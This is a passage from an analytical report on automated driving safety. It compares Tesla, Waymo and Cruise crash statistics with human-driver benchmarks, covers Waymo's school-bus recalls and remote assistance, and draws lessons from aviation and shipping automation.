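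| | Share of miles on motorways | One crash per |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 90% | 3.1 million miles |
| Automation off | 30% | 1.3 million miles |

The automation looks 2.4 times as safe even though it has no effect. Drivers also switch it off or take over in difficult conditions, so some of the most dangerous miles on any type of road count as manual driving. Tesla partly corrects for this by attributing a crash to Autopilot if Autopilot was switched off within the five seconds before impact.

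Insurance data allow a better comparison because they cover similar cars with and without the equipment. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars based on insurance claims and police reports. The studies found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that collision warnings and automatic braking already prevented. The systems studied were older, so the result does not rule out a benefit from newer ones.

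Such studies could also miss a real effect, because they compare all of a car's crashes, not just those with the automation on. If drivers had 5 per cent of their crashes in conditions where they would use the system, and it prevented half of those, total crashes would fall by only 2.5 per cent. Researchers would need more than 12,000 crashes in each group to distinguish that difference from chance. A harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect. The lack of a clear result is still informative, because a benefit close to the one Tesla's figures suggest should be easier to find, at least among motorway crashes.

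Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cuts rear-end crashes by about half in similar comparisons. Partial automation makes driving safer only if any benefit from steadier driving outweighs the loss of attention, and the evidence so far does not show that it does.

Crash reports to the regulator cannot settle the question yet. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation, but they can report only the ones they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from NTSB investigators. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data may therefore appear to have more crashes than a competitor whose cars do not.

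The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that new cars with partial automation notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and record whether the system was on and what alerts it gave. That would improve the count of crashes. Calculating a crash rate would also require manufacturers to publish, for each type of road, how many miles customers drive with the system on and with it off.

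## Cars with no driver

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes mileage figures of a kind that makers of supervised systems mostly don't publish. Its cars operate at SAE Level 4, so no human driver is responsible for them. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

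That is enough driving to compare unsupervised cars with human drivers on the same streets. The newest comparison comes from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result. But its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact with something while driving, regardless of who was at fault, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions. The intervals include chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty in the human estimate.

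| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The figure in the top row is the least certain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, and leaves the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

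Waymo's safety advantage has lasted as its service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier Waymo study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, of which they had 88, compared with an expected 169. A car has less control over whether the vehicle behind hits it than over whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

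### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate in the counties where it operates by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in crashes, taken from police records, by the miles driven there. It leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little, and then makes two adjustments that both raise the human rate.

The first correction is for unreported crashes. People fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own to NHTSA. Waymo therefore divides the police figure by 0.68 to estimate the total. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

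The other adjustment is for location. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so Waymo weights each part of a city by the miles its cars drive there. This is reasonable, but the result depends on it more than is apparent from the headline figures. More than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes come from San Francisco, where Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers at 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

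We can check these rates against *Rise of the machines*, a study by IIHS, the insurers' research body. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated human crash rates for whole urban areas, without weighting them by location or correcting for unreported crashes. If we also remove the correction for unreported crashes from Waymo's figures, the two benchmarks for injury crashes almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high as IIHS's.

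Much of that gap probably arises because the IIHS area includes quieter suburbs. As a harsh test of Waymo's cars, we can still use the IIHS rate for San Francisco and drop the correction for unreported crashes everywhere. Human drivers would then have had about 425 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars had 183, which is 57 per cent fewer.

### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues also counted the crashes differently. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes that companies running Level 4 cars had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22 per cent). Most of the rest were very minor.

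Only Waymo had published its mileage, so only its crash rate could be calculated. Over about 50 million driverless miles, its cars had 64 crashes that a person would have reported, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

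The study is a preprint, and its main judgement is subjective. The researchers included the doubtful cases, which counts against Waymo, and did not add the crashes that people fail to report.

Teoh and colleagues also tested the concern that automated cars brake without reason and get hit from behind. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a problem. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, where about 22 such crashes would again be expected at the human rate.

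The results were weaker in some cities and for crashes with cyclists. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where its cars had driven little. Its cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected, but three crashes are too few to rule out either a large reduction or a large increase. Waymo's newer and larger count shows 86 per cent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

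Injury crashes are also hard to compare because a driverless car may have nobody inside to injure. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was empty. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, though having fewer people at risk could also count as a benefit. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

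### Average, attentive and impaired drivers

These comparisons use the average human driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that this average includes people who are impaired, drowsy or briefly inattentive. Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

Nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Death counts give a rough idea of how much impairment matters. NHTSA counted 40,901 road deaths in the United States in 2023. Of these, 12,429 were in crashes with a driver over the legal alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent, and 3,275 were in crashes involving distraction. The two groups together make up at most 38 per cent of deaths, since some crashes involved both.

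Suppose that drink and distraction account for the same share of injury crashes, 38 per cent. If we remove those crashes from the human record but keep all the miles, the remaining rate is 62 per cent of the average. Waymo's rate, at 18 per cent of the average, would still be about 70 per cent lower. Sober and attentive drivers would match Waymo's rate only if drink and distraction accounted for 82 per cent of injury crashes, or 57 per cent on the harsher count. The true share is certainly above the official one, because police can seldom prove that a driver was looking away, but nobody knows by how much.

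In 2022 Waymo described a model of an attentive driver, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". This imaginary driver is always sober, always watches the danger and reacts as quickly as a person in that state would. Waymo tested the model and its own driving system in computer reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent.

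On those figures, the machine had a third fewer crashes than the attentive person. Its advantage over the average person was much larger, at four-fifths fewer. Attention alone would have prevented most of the crashes. The study used Waymo's own model, a small set of crashes and software that is now old, so the exact ratio means little.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across a street near her school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's claim that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

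If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the machine only needs to start about a quarter of a second sooner to produce that difference, so the claim is plausible. But it compares reactions from the same starting speed, and a careful parent might have driven past a school at drop-off time at 10 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby, which a model of only the last second does not test.

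The comparison with an impaired or inattentive driver is easier. These drivers raise the average crash rate, so their own rate must be above it. If drunk drivers covered 3 per cent of all miles and accounted for 30 per cent of deaths, to use invented figures, their death rate per mile would be ten times the average, and everyone else's would be 28 per cent below it. A machine with a crash rate clearly below the average is therefore much safer than a drunk driver, and Waymo's cars are clearly below the average for every type of crash common enough to measure.

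The average also includes old cars, while Waymo's are new. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in cars built between 2018 and 2021. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims and 86 per cent fewer property damage claims, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

### How many miles without a death

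Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than people do. If deaths occur at random at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is:

*P* = *e*^(−*λn*)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that their true death rate is no higher than *λ* per mile, driverless cars must travel at least *n* = 3.00/*λ* miles without a death. If their true rate were *λ*, the chance of travelling that far without a death would be 5 per cent. For the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles.

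Waymo's total was 271.3 million miles in June 2026, just short of 275 million. Its cars had driven "more than 220 million" by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so they were adding about 50 million miles a quarter and would have passed 275 million in July.

But the calculation assumes no deaths, and every fatal crash raises the distance needed. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the crash still counts because the statistics for human drivers also include drivers who were not at fault.

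The right human rate for comparison is also uncertain. The national rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), but it includes freeways and country roads. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 2.2 vehicles were in a fatal crash per 100 million miles driven on roads other than freeways. This rate covers driving closer to Waymo's and counts vehicles in the same way as the other comparisons.

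| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Depending on the row and column of the table, Waymo has either already passed the test or needs more than two more years at its present pace. The company takes the cautious view that it has not driven enough to test deaths separately, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

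Passing the test would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers, and only if the future resembles the past. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and each new version could be better or worse. The formula also assumes that each death is independent of the others, but thousands of cars that run the same program may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make theirs separately.

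### Faults that every car shares

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo drove past such a bus. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred, because Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 school bus incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. The cars often stopped correctly for a bus but then set off again too early, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes as the defect. Waymo had already updated the software in all of its roughly 3,000 cars by the time it filed the recall in December.

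CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations by January 2026, and a Waymo passed another Austin school bus on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covered 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after the repair.

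In January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the Austin incidents up to then had led to a collision. He also said that Waymo's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, and handled them better than people do. Human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, but they also encounter far more buses. To compare the two groups' violation rates, we would need to know how many stopped buses each group met, and Peña did not give that figure.

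The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling, and Waymo refused. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars during those hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks what rule a company should use to decide when to stop operating after repeated, documented violations. Crash statistics don't settle this question, because they don't show faults that have not yet hurt anyone, and one injured child would hardly change the totals.

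Waymo found other shared faults in 2026. On faster roads, its cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but then drive into the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On freeways, some cars failed to recognise construction zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards. In Austin, investigators are also looking into cars that went past lowered railway barriers and one that drove the wrong way on a university campus, Audacy reports.

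When power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the dead traffic lights caused driverless cars to stop, blocking other vehicles. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, describe this as one of a series of mishaps. Stopping is the usual fallback for a driverless car and is normally safer than carrying on, but it works less well when hundreds of cars stop at once.

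Some remedies are also faster when all the cars run the same program. While it worked on a permanent repair for the flooding fault, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed the maps in every affected car. It also restricted freeway driving until it could find the cause of the problem with construction zones. No authority can expect every human driver in a city to obey an instruction to avoid flooded roads. But an update can reach every car quickly and still not work, as the school bus case shows.

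### Cruise and Tesla

Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. That month a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then wrongly classed the crash as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath.

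Pulling over was a fallback meant to leave the car in a safe place, but in this case it was the most harmful thing the car could do. Almost any driver would have got out to look before pulling over.

Cruise's first reports of the crash to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors later closed the taxi business. The omission also matters for crash statistics, because the figures for driverless cars depend on what companies report.

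The companies' crash rates seemed to differ even before then. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes in San Francisco, when Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Test cars with a human supervisor aboard crashed about as often as ordinary cars and were not obviously safer than Waymo's driverless cars. The comparison cannot show what the supervisors contributed, because it included minor crashes and because companies use supervisors while a system is still immature.

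Tesla began carrying passengers in driverless taxis in Austin in June 2025, with a monitor, an employee who sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In January 2026 it started offering some rides without a monitor. Monitored rides are supervised automation even though the driver's seat is empty, so a crash rate that combined them with unmonitored rides would not describe either kind.

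Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for its driverless cars, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency, so it can include every company. If cars avoid crashes at intersections especially well, those crashes become a smaller share of the total. But if a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every type, the mix would stay the same, so this method cannot replace mileage data.

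### What remote staff can do

Driverless cars still have people to help them. When a Waymo car encounters a situation it cannot interpret, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker, who sees the car's surroundings and replies. The worker can also suggest where the car should go. According to the NTSB, a worker in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision in Santa Monica and later directed the car to the kerb.

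Remote assistance differs from supervision because the car's software determines when a person is consulted. A supervisor is supposed to notice errors that the machine has missed, but a remote worker sees only the cases that the software has flagged as uncertain, and the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow with high confidence, nobody is watching who could correct it. The catch rate for such errors, *c* in the accident rate formula *f* × (1 − *c*), is zero.

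Many sudden collisions would happen too fast for remote workers to prevent, even if they watched all the time. An average takeover takes 2.7 seconds, and in that time the car in Santa Monica would have travelled more than 20 metres, even with no delay in the video link. Waymo's low crash rate must therefore come mainly from the automated driving.

Workers can still influence the results by helping the car before a situation becomes dangerous. Their influence depends partly on how often the cars ask for help, a figure missing from Waymo's account of its safety record. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, a fleet of 3,000 cars would have about 90 requests open at any moment, and far more during a power failure.

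A remote worker's answer can also make matters worse. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote staff the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

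The automated system had responded correctly, and a person overruled it. The worker was answering one narrow question through cameras, with much less information than a driver at the scene would have had. But the drivers of five other vehicles, who could see the bus directly, also passed it while it was stopped.

Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance consistent with good industry practice. School Bus Fleet reports that the arrangement has nevertheless drawn a Senate investigation into how driverless car companies use remote staff. NHTSA's crash data cannot show how often remote staff contribute to a crash, because the agency puts those who give advice in the same category as those who steer the car. Teoh and colleagues have asked the agency to record the two separately, and to require every company to report the miles its cars drive by month, by place and by whether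 anyone was supervising.

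## How far cars resemble aircraft and ships

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the controls, which no airline does. In *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?*, former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart noted that aviation had been adding automation for decades and still had not removed the pilot, even though it operates in a far more orderly setting than a street. Some people take this history as proof that drivers will be poor supervisors, others as a reason to keep a person in the car. The differences between cars and aircraft affect these two conclusions differently.

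### The argument from trained people

Banks, Plant and Stanton, of the University of Southampton, argue for the analogy in *Driving aviation forward*. Airline pilots are highly trained, closely regulated and long experienced with automation, yet they still lose track of which mode it is in. Drivers get no training in handling such equipment, so we should expect them to make the same mistakes. The lapses of ships' officers also support this argument.

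The argument holds if supervising a car is at least as hard as supervising an airliner or a ship. If it were much easier, an untrained person might do as well as a pilot. The argument also establishes only that pilots sometimes fail, not how often. But all 13 crews in the BEA's sample of iced-probe incidents kept control. Because the argument concerns human supervisors, it is no basis for predicting how a car without one will perform.

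In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) summarises a paper he wrote with the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins. They argue that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security. Norman thinks automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job but not all of it, and he calls the legal requirement that drivers be ready to take over "very misguided". Bruce Landsberg, then a member of the NTSB, similarly told Bigelow (2021) in *Learning by Deadly Example* that automation works very well most of the time, "and therein lies the problem".

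Antonello De Galicia, a safety engineer at Jaguar Land Rover who had worked at Airbus, told Bigelow, "It's not comparable." The article also notes that pilots have more time to respond and far more training. Both differences make the driver's job harder, so they strengthen the prediction that drivers will supervise badly, but they weaken the case for expecting aviation's remedies to work in a car. Frank Flemisch, a professor at RWTH Aachen University who has worked in both industries, says carmakers have to translate aviation's lessons rather than copy its techniques.

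### Minutes at sea, seconds on the road

In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, Casner says that an airliner is "eight miles high", so its pilots usually have minutes to sort out a problem, while a driver may have one second. Eight miles is a slight overstatement, but the accidents in earlier sections show a similar range in the time available to respond.

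| Accident | Early sign of danger | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Verity and Polesie | AIS data predicts a very close pass | 45 minutes |
| Solong | Tanker appears on radar | 37 minutes |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot disconnects | 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| Überlingen | TCAS traffic advisory | 50 seconds |
| Potomac | TCAS traffic advisory in the jet | 19 seconds |
| Uber car in Tempe | Radar detects the pedestrian | 5.6 seconds |

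People failed in every row of the table, so time alone doesn't make a supervisor reliable, but it does determine how inattentive a supervisor can be and still respond in time. Suppose someone glances up briefly every 30 seconds. On the Solong, that person would have had more than 70 chances to see the tanker. In Tempe, a driver who needed the average 2.7 seconds to react would have had to look up within the first 2.9 seconds. There is about a one in ten chance of that, and some of those glances would still come too late to help much.

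Norman thinks 2.7 seconds is far too short. He estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice that something is wrong and understand it. In ten seconds, a car at 60 mph travels almost 900 feet. The 2.7 seconds covers only a driver's first reaction, which may be enough for an obvious obstacle, but a driver who has to work out why the car is drifting may need ten seconds or more.

Human supervision is much weaker in cars than in ships or cruising aircraft because people have less time to act. A fully automated car can watch in all directions without a break and brake within a fraction of a second, so it is better suited than a person to short emergencies. But it has to respond correctly by itself, because no remote worker could help in time.

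### Training and the second pilot

Aviation's experience suggests that training helps, though the size of the benefit is hard to establish. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) describes how advanced autopilots spread from 1983 and reached about half the American airline fleet by 1996. The crash rate stayed level over that period, even though manufacturers had put more explanation into the manuals, which grew from 342 pages for the Boeing 727 in 1970 to 1,500 for the 757 in 1983 and about 2,700 for the Airbus A320 now. Casner and Hutchins credit the later fall in crashes to airlines beginning to teach pilots how the automation behaves, how their own attention drifts, and how to work as a team with a machine that may be wrong.

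Hart instead attributes much the same improvement to voluntary collaboration. He says that American airlines cut their fatality rate by 80 per cent from the mid-1990s by telling each other about safety problems. Both changes probably contributed, but we cannot separate their effects using yearly crash figures, so we cannot tell from either account how much training alone would help drivers.

Drivers begin with much less preparation than pilots. In 2014 Europe's aviation regulator proposed initial training in teamwork and workload of at least eight hours for pilots flying complex aircraft alone and 24 hours for those flying in crews. Nobody requires a comparable course for a partially automated car. Casner and Hutchins cite surveys from around 2018 in which a fifth of drivers did not know whether their own car had certain functions, and 11 per cent would consider napping, reading or watching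 a film while a motorway system was on. Car systems have improved since, but the more recent IIHS survey shows that some owners still treat them as fully self-driving.

Casner and Hutchins propose that drivers learn the functions, logic and limits of their car's automation. In one manual, they found a warning that the system might not detect pedestrians below a certain height. They cite studies in which even simple advice lastingly changed how drivers viewed and used automation. But such advice did not prevent the collisions on Victor's test track. Such lessons may do more to improve drivers' decisions about when to switch the system on than their response when it fails.

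Simulators, aviation's best teaching tool, are also less useful for cars. Hart lists several reasons: streets vary more than flights, drivers differ more in skill than pilots, and some carmakers change the software after the sale. A pilot can rehearse a failure in a simulator that closely matches the real cockpit, but a software update might change a car after its driver had trained for it.

Pilots and drivers also have different reasons for being at the controls. Airlines pay pilots to monitor. Hutchins told Scientific American that nobody will buy a partly automated car just to watch it, because people want to do more of the eating, phoning and fiddling they already do at the wheel. British drivers spend about 235 hours a year driving, according to a government figure cited by Banks and colleagues, and part of the appeal of automation is being able to use that time for other things.

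Airline pilots also have a colleague beside them, though this does not always prevent accidents. In December 1972, the three crew members of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet near Miami while they investigated a landing-gear light that had not come on. Six minutes passed before they realised that something had happened to their altitude. Seconds later the aircraft hit the Everglades, killing 99 of the 176 people aboard. Still, pilots have procedures for checking each other, whereas most drivers are alone or with a passenger who is not watching the road.

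All of this weakens supervision in cars, but it does not make full automation harder, because a driverless car does not need a trained driver. If anything, poor supervision strengthens the case for removing the driver, provided the car can drive itself well enough.

### Crowded roads and silent pedestrians

Air traffic controllers resolve most conflicts between aircraft before pilots need a collision warning. Over Europe, TCAS issued a resolution advisory about once in 6,567 flight hours. Cars have no equivalent of these controllers. On an ordinary two-lane road, two oncoming cars, each travelling at 60 mph, approach each other at 120 mph and pass perhaps two metres apart. If one drifts towards the other at a metre per second, it crosses that gap in two seconds.

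Ships fall between aircraft and cars. They may have open water around them and a traffic centre ashore, but the centre mostly advises. Its staff can also make a bad situation worse, as they may have done for the Polesie.

Cars have no traffic controllers, so a supervising driver is the last human safeguard, and often the only one. Full automation is also harder, because the car has to do the controller's work as well as the pilot's. But in dense traffic a driverless car meets other road users all the time, so developers can find its faults sooner than those of a system that faces a real conflict once every several thousand hours.

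Another difference is that aircraft and ships usually signal their presence through transponders and AIS. Pedestrians, cyclists and fallen cargo transmit nothing, so a car has to use its own sensors to detect them, identify them and predict their movement. Uber's system failed at the last two steps. Automatic braking also prevents far fewer pedestrian crashes than rear-end crashes.

Systems that rely on such signals may treat a missing signal as empty space. Hart describes a collision on Washington's Metrorail in 2009, when the control system briefly lost track of a stopped train and the train behind automatically accelerated towards it. An alarm sounded in the control centre, but it went off several hundred times a day and staff largely ignored it. The operator of the second train saw the stopped one too late to prevent the crash, in which nine people died. A car that detects obstacles directly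 does not need them to send a signal.

The absence of signals makes cars harder to automate fully, but it may make them slightly easier to supervise, because the driver can see most dangers through the windscreen. The crew of Air France 447 had only instruments to go by, whereas a driver who looks up can see a stationary car. However, some of Victor's drivers saw the obstacle and still hit it.

### A car can stop

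A car that brakes hard from 60 mph stops in less than four seconds. In an aircraft, the crew or the automation has to keep flying until it lands, and the crew of Qantas 72 needed about an hour to reach a runway.

The strongest reason to think that full automation may be easier in a car than in an airliner is that a car can stop. If its software cannot interpret a situation, it can slow the car while it is still safe and signal for help. An airliner's software has to handle a fault in flight, perhaps hours from land, and then land the plane. A supervised car can also stop if its driver ignores repeated warnings.

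Stopping works only when the machine detects that something is wrong and can stop in a suitable place. The two BlueCruise cars hit vehicles that had stopped on motorways, and the Solong hit a ship at anchor.

Designers and maintainers can still make errors when there is no operator. Hart cites a driverless train at Miami International Airport that ran into another in 2008 because of a maintenance mistake. The setting was about as simple as it could be for automation, with a fixed track and no human drivers in the way.

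### Learning in both directions

Hart thinks the car industry lacks aviation's habit of sharing information. Airlines do not advertise that they are safer than their competitors, so they have little to lose by telling each other what nearly went wrong. Carmakers compete on safety, which helps them sell new equipment but discourages them from discussing failures.

His description is partly out of date. Carmakers now pool data on automatic braking through PARTS, and Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage. But crash data leaves out near misses. Better sharing would help both supervised and driverless cars, though it would help driverless ones sooner, because a developer can turn a competitor's lesson into software for every car it runs.

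Banks and colleagues argue that aviation should also learn from cars. Airliner designers have traditionally debated whether the automation should be able to override the pilot, as Airbus tends to allow, or the pilot should have final authority, as at Boeing. Cars combine the two approaches, since a driver can override adaptive cruise control at any time but automatic emergency braking acts by itself. The researchers are most interested in shared control, in which person and machine both act on the vehicle and either can change how much control each has. In their example, a Tesla changes lanes at the driver's request unless its software classifies the move as unsafe.

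They think shared control would suit cockpits, where the pilot will remain in charge for some time. The idea is reasonable, but they offer little evidence that it works in an aircraft. They also acknowledge that the first fatal Autopilot crash showed that shared control does not eliminate overtrust. Stanton himself, together with Young, later argued that either a person or a machine should be in control, not both. The research on adjustable steering that the NTSB cites gives shared control some support, at least as a way to keep drivers involved.

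### The same failure rate on two baselines

The more dangerous an activity is, the more accidents automation can prevent, and so the more new ones it can cause while still improving safety. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Assuming an average speed of 30 mph, that is roughly 300 deaths per billion hours of driving. The table compares driving with a hypothetical activity that is 30 times safer. In both cases, automation is assumed to prevent half of the existing deaths and introduce failures that cause 20 new ones per billion hours.

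| Deaths per billion hours | Before | Prevented | New | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 300 | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| A much safer activity | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The same machine would cut road deaths by more than 40% but make the safer activity two and a half times as deadly. In general, when the baseline death rate is *b*, automation that prevents a share *p* of those deaths is worthwhile only if it causes new deaths at a rate below *p* × *b*.

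Airliners were already very safe when recent automation arrived, so an airline cannot accept a machine that is merely better than a typical driver. A driverless car can fail at a rate that would ground an airliner and still save lives. Each airliner accident can also do more harm, since an airliner may carry hundreds of people. Both differences weaken the argument that cars need a human supervisor because aircraft still have one.

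The argument is weaker for cars with automatic emergency braking, which already crash less often and so leave fewer crashes for further automation to prevent. A high baseline crash rate also does not justify poor supervision. If partial automation prevents few additional crashes, as the insurance studies suggest, even a small number of new crashes caused by poor supervision could cancel the benefit.

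### Europe's study of single-pilot airliners

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, and perhaps later letting one pilot operate the whole flight alone. Researchers from several institutes recently examined what would happen with one fewer pilot at the controls. They reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

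AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* reported in June 2025 that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two with present cockpits. This applied even to the milder proposal, in which a second pilot is asleep a few metres away.

*D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) explains why a sleeping pilot is a weak backup. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, they have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask. The pilot who stays awake may not stay alert either. In one of two simulator experiments, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other, a pilot dealing with a medical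 emergency chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error went unnoticed until the second pilot returned.

In a less alarming finding, crews handled an engine fire equally well after a period with one pilot, although the sample was small and the pilot who had been sleeping was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Airlines may already let one of two pilots nap for up to 45 minutes, but the proposed single-pilot periods last two hours or more.

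The other difficulty is noticing that a pilot can no longer fly. *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. On charter-type flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. On scheduled airlines there were 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The contrast shows how well a second pilot handles incapacitation, but it may exaggerate the risk of flying alone, because a lone pilot who felt ill and recovered might never appear in an accident database.

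Milder impairment is much more common. Pilots who answered the survey noticed it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, including cases of severe tiredness. That is almost twice a year for someone who flies 850 hours a year. In an older experiment, colleagues took a minute and a half on average to detect it, during which a car at 60 mph would travel a mile and a half.

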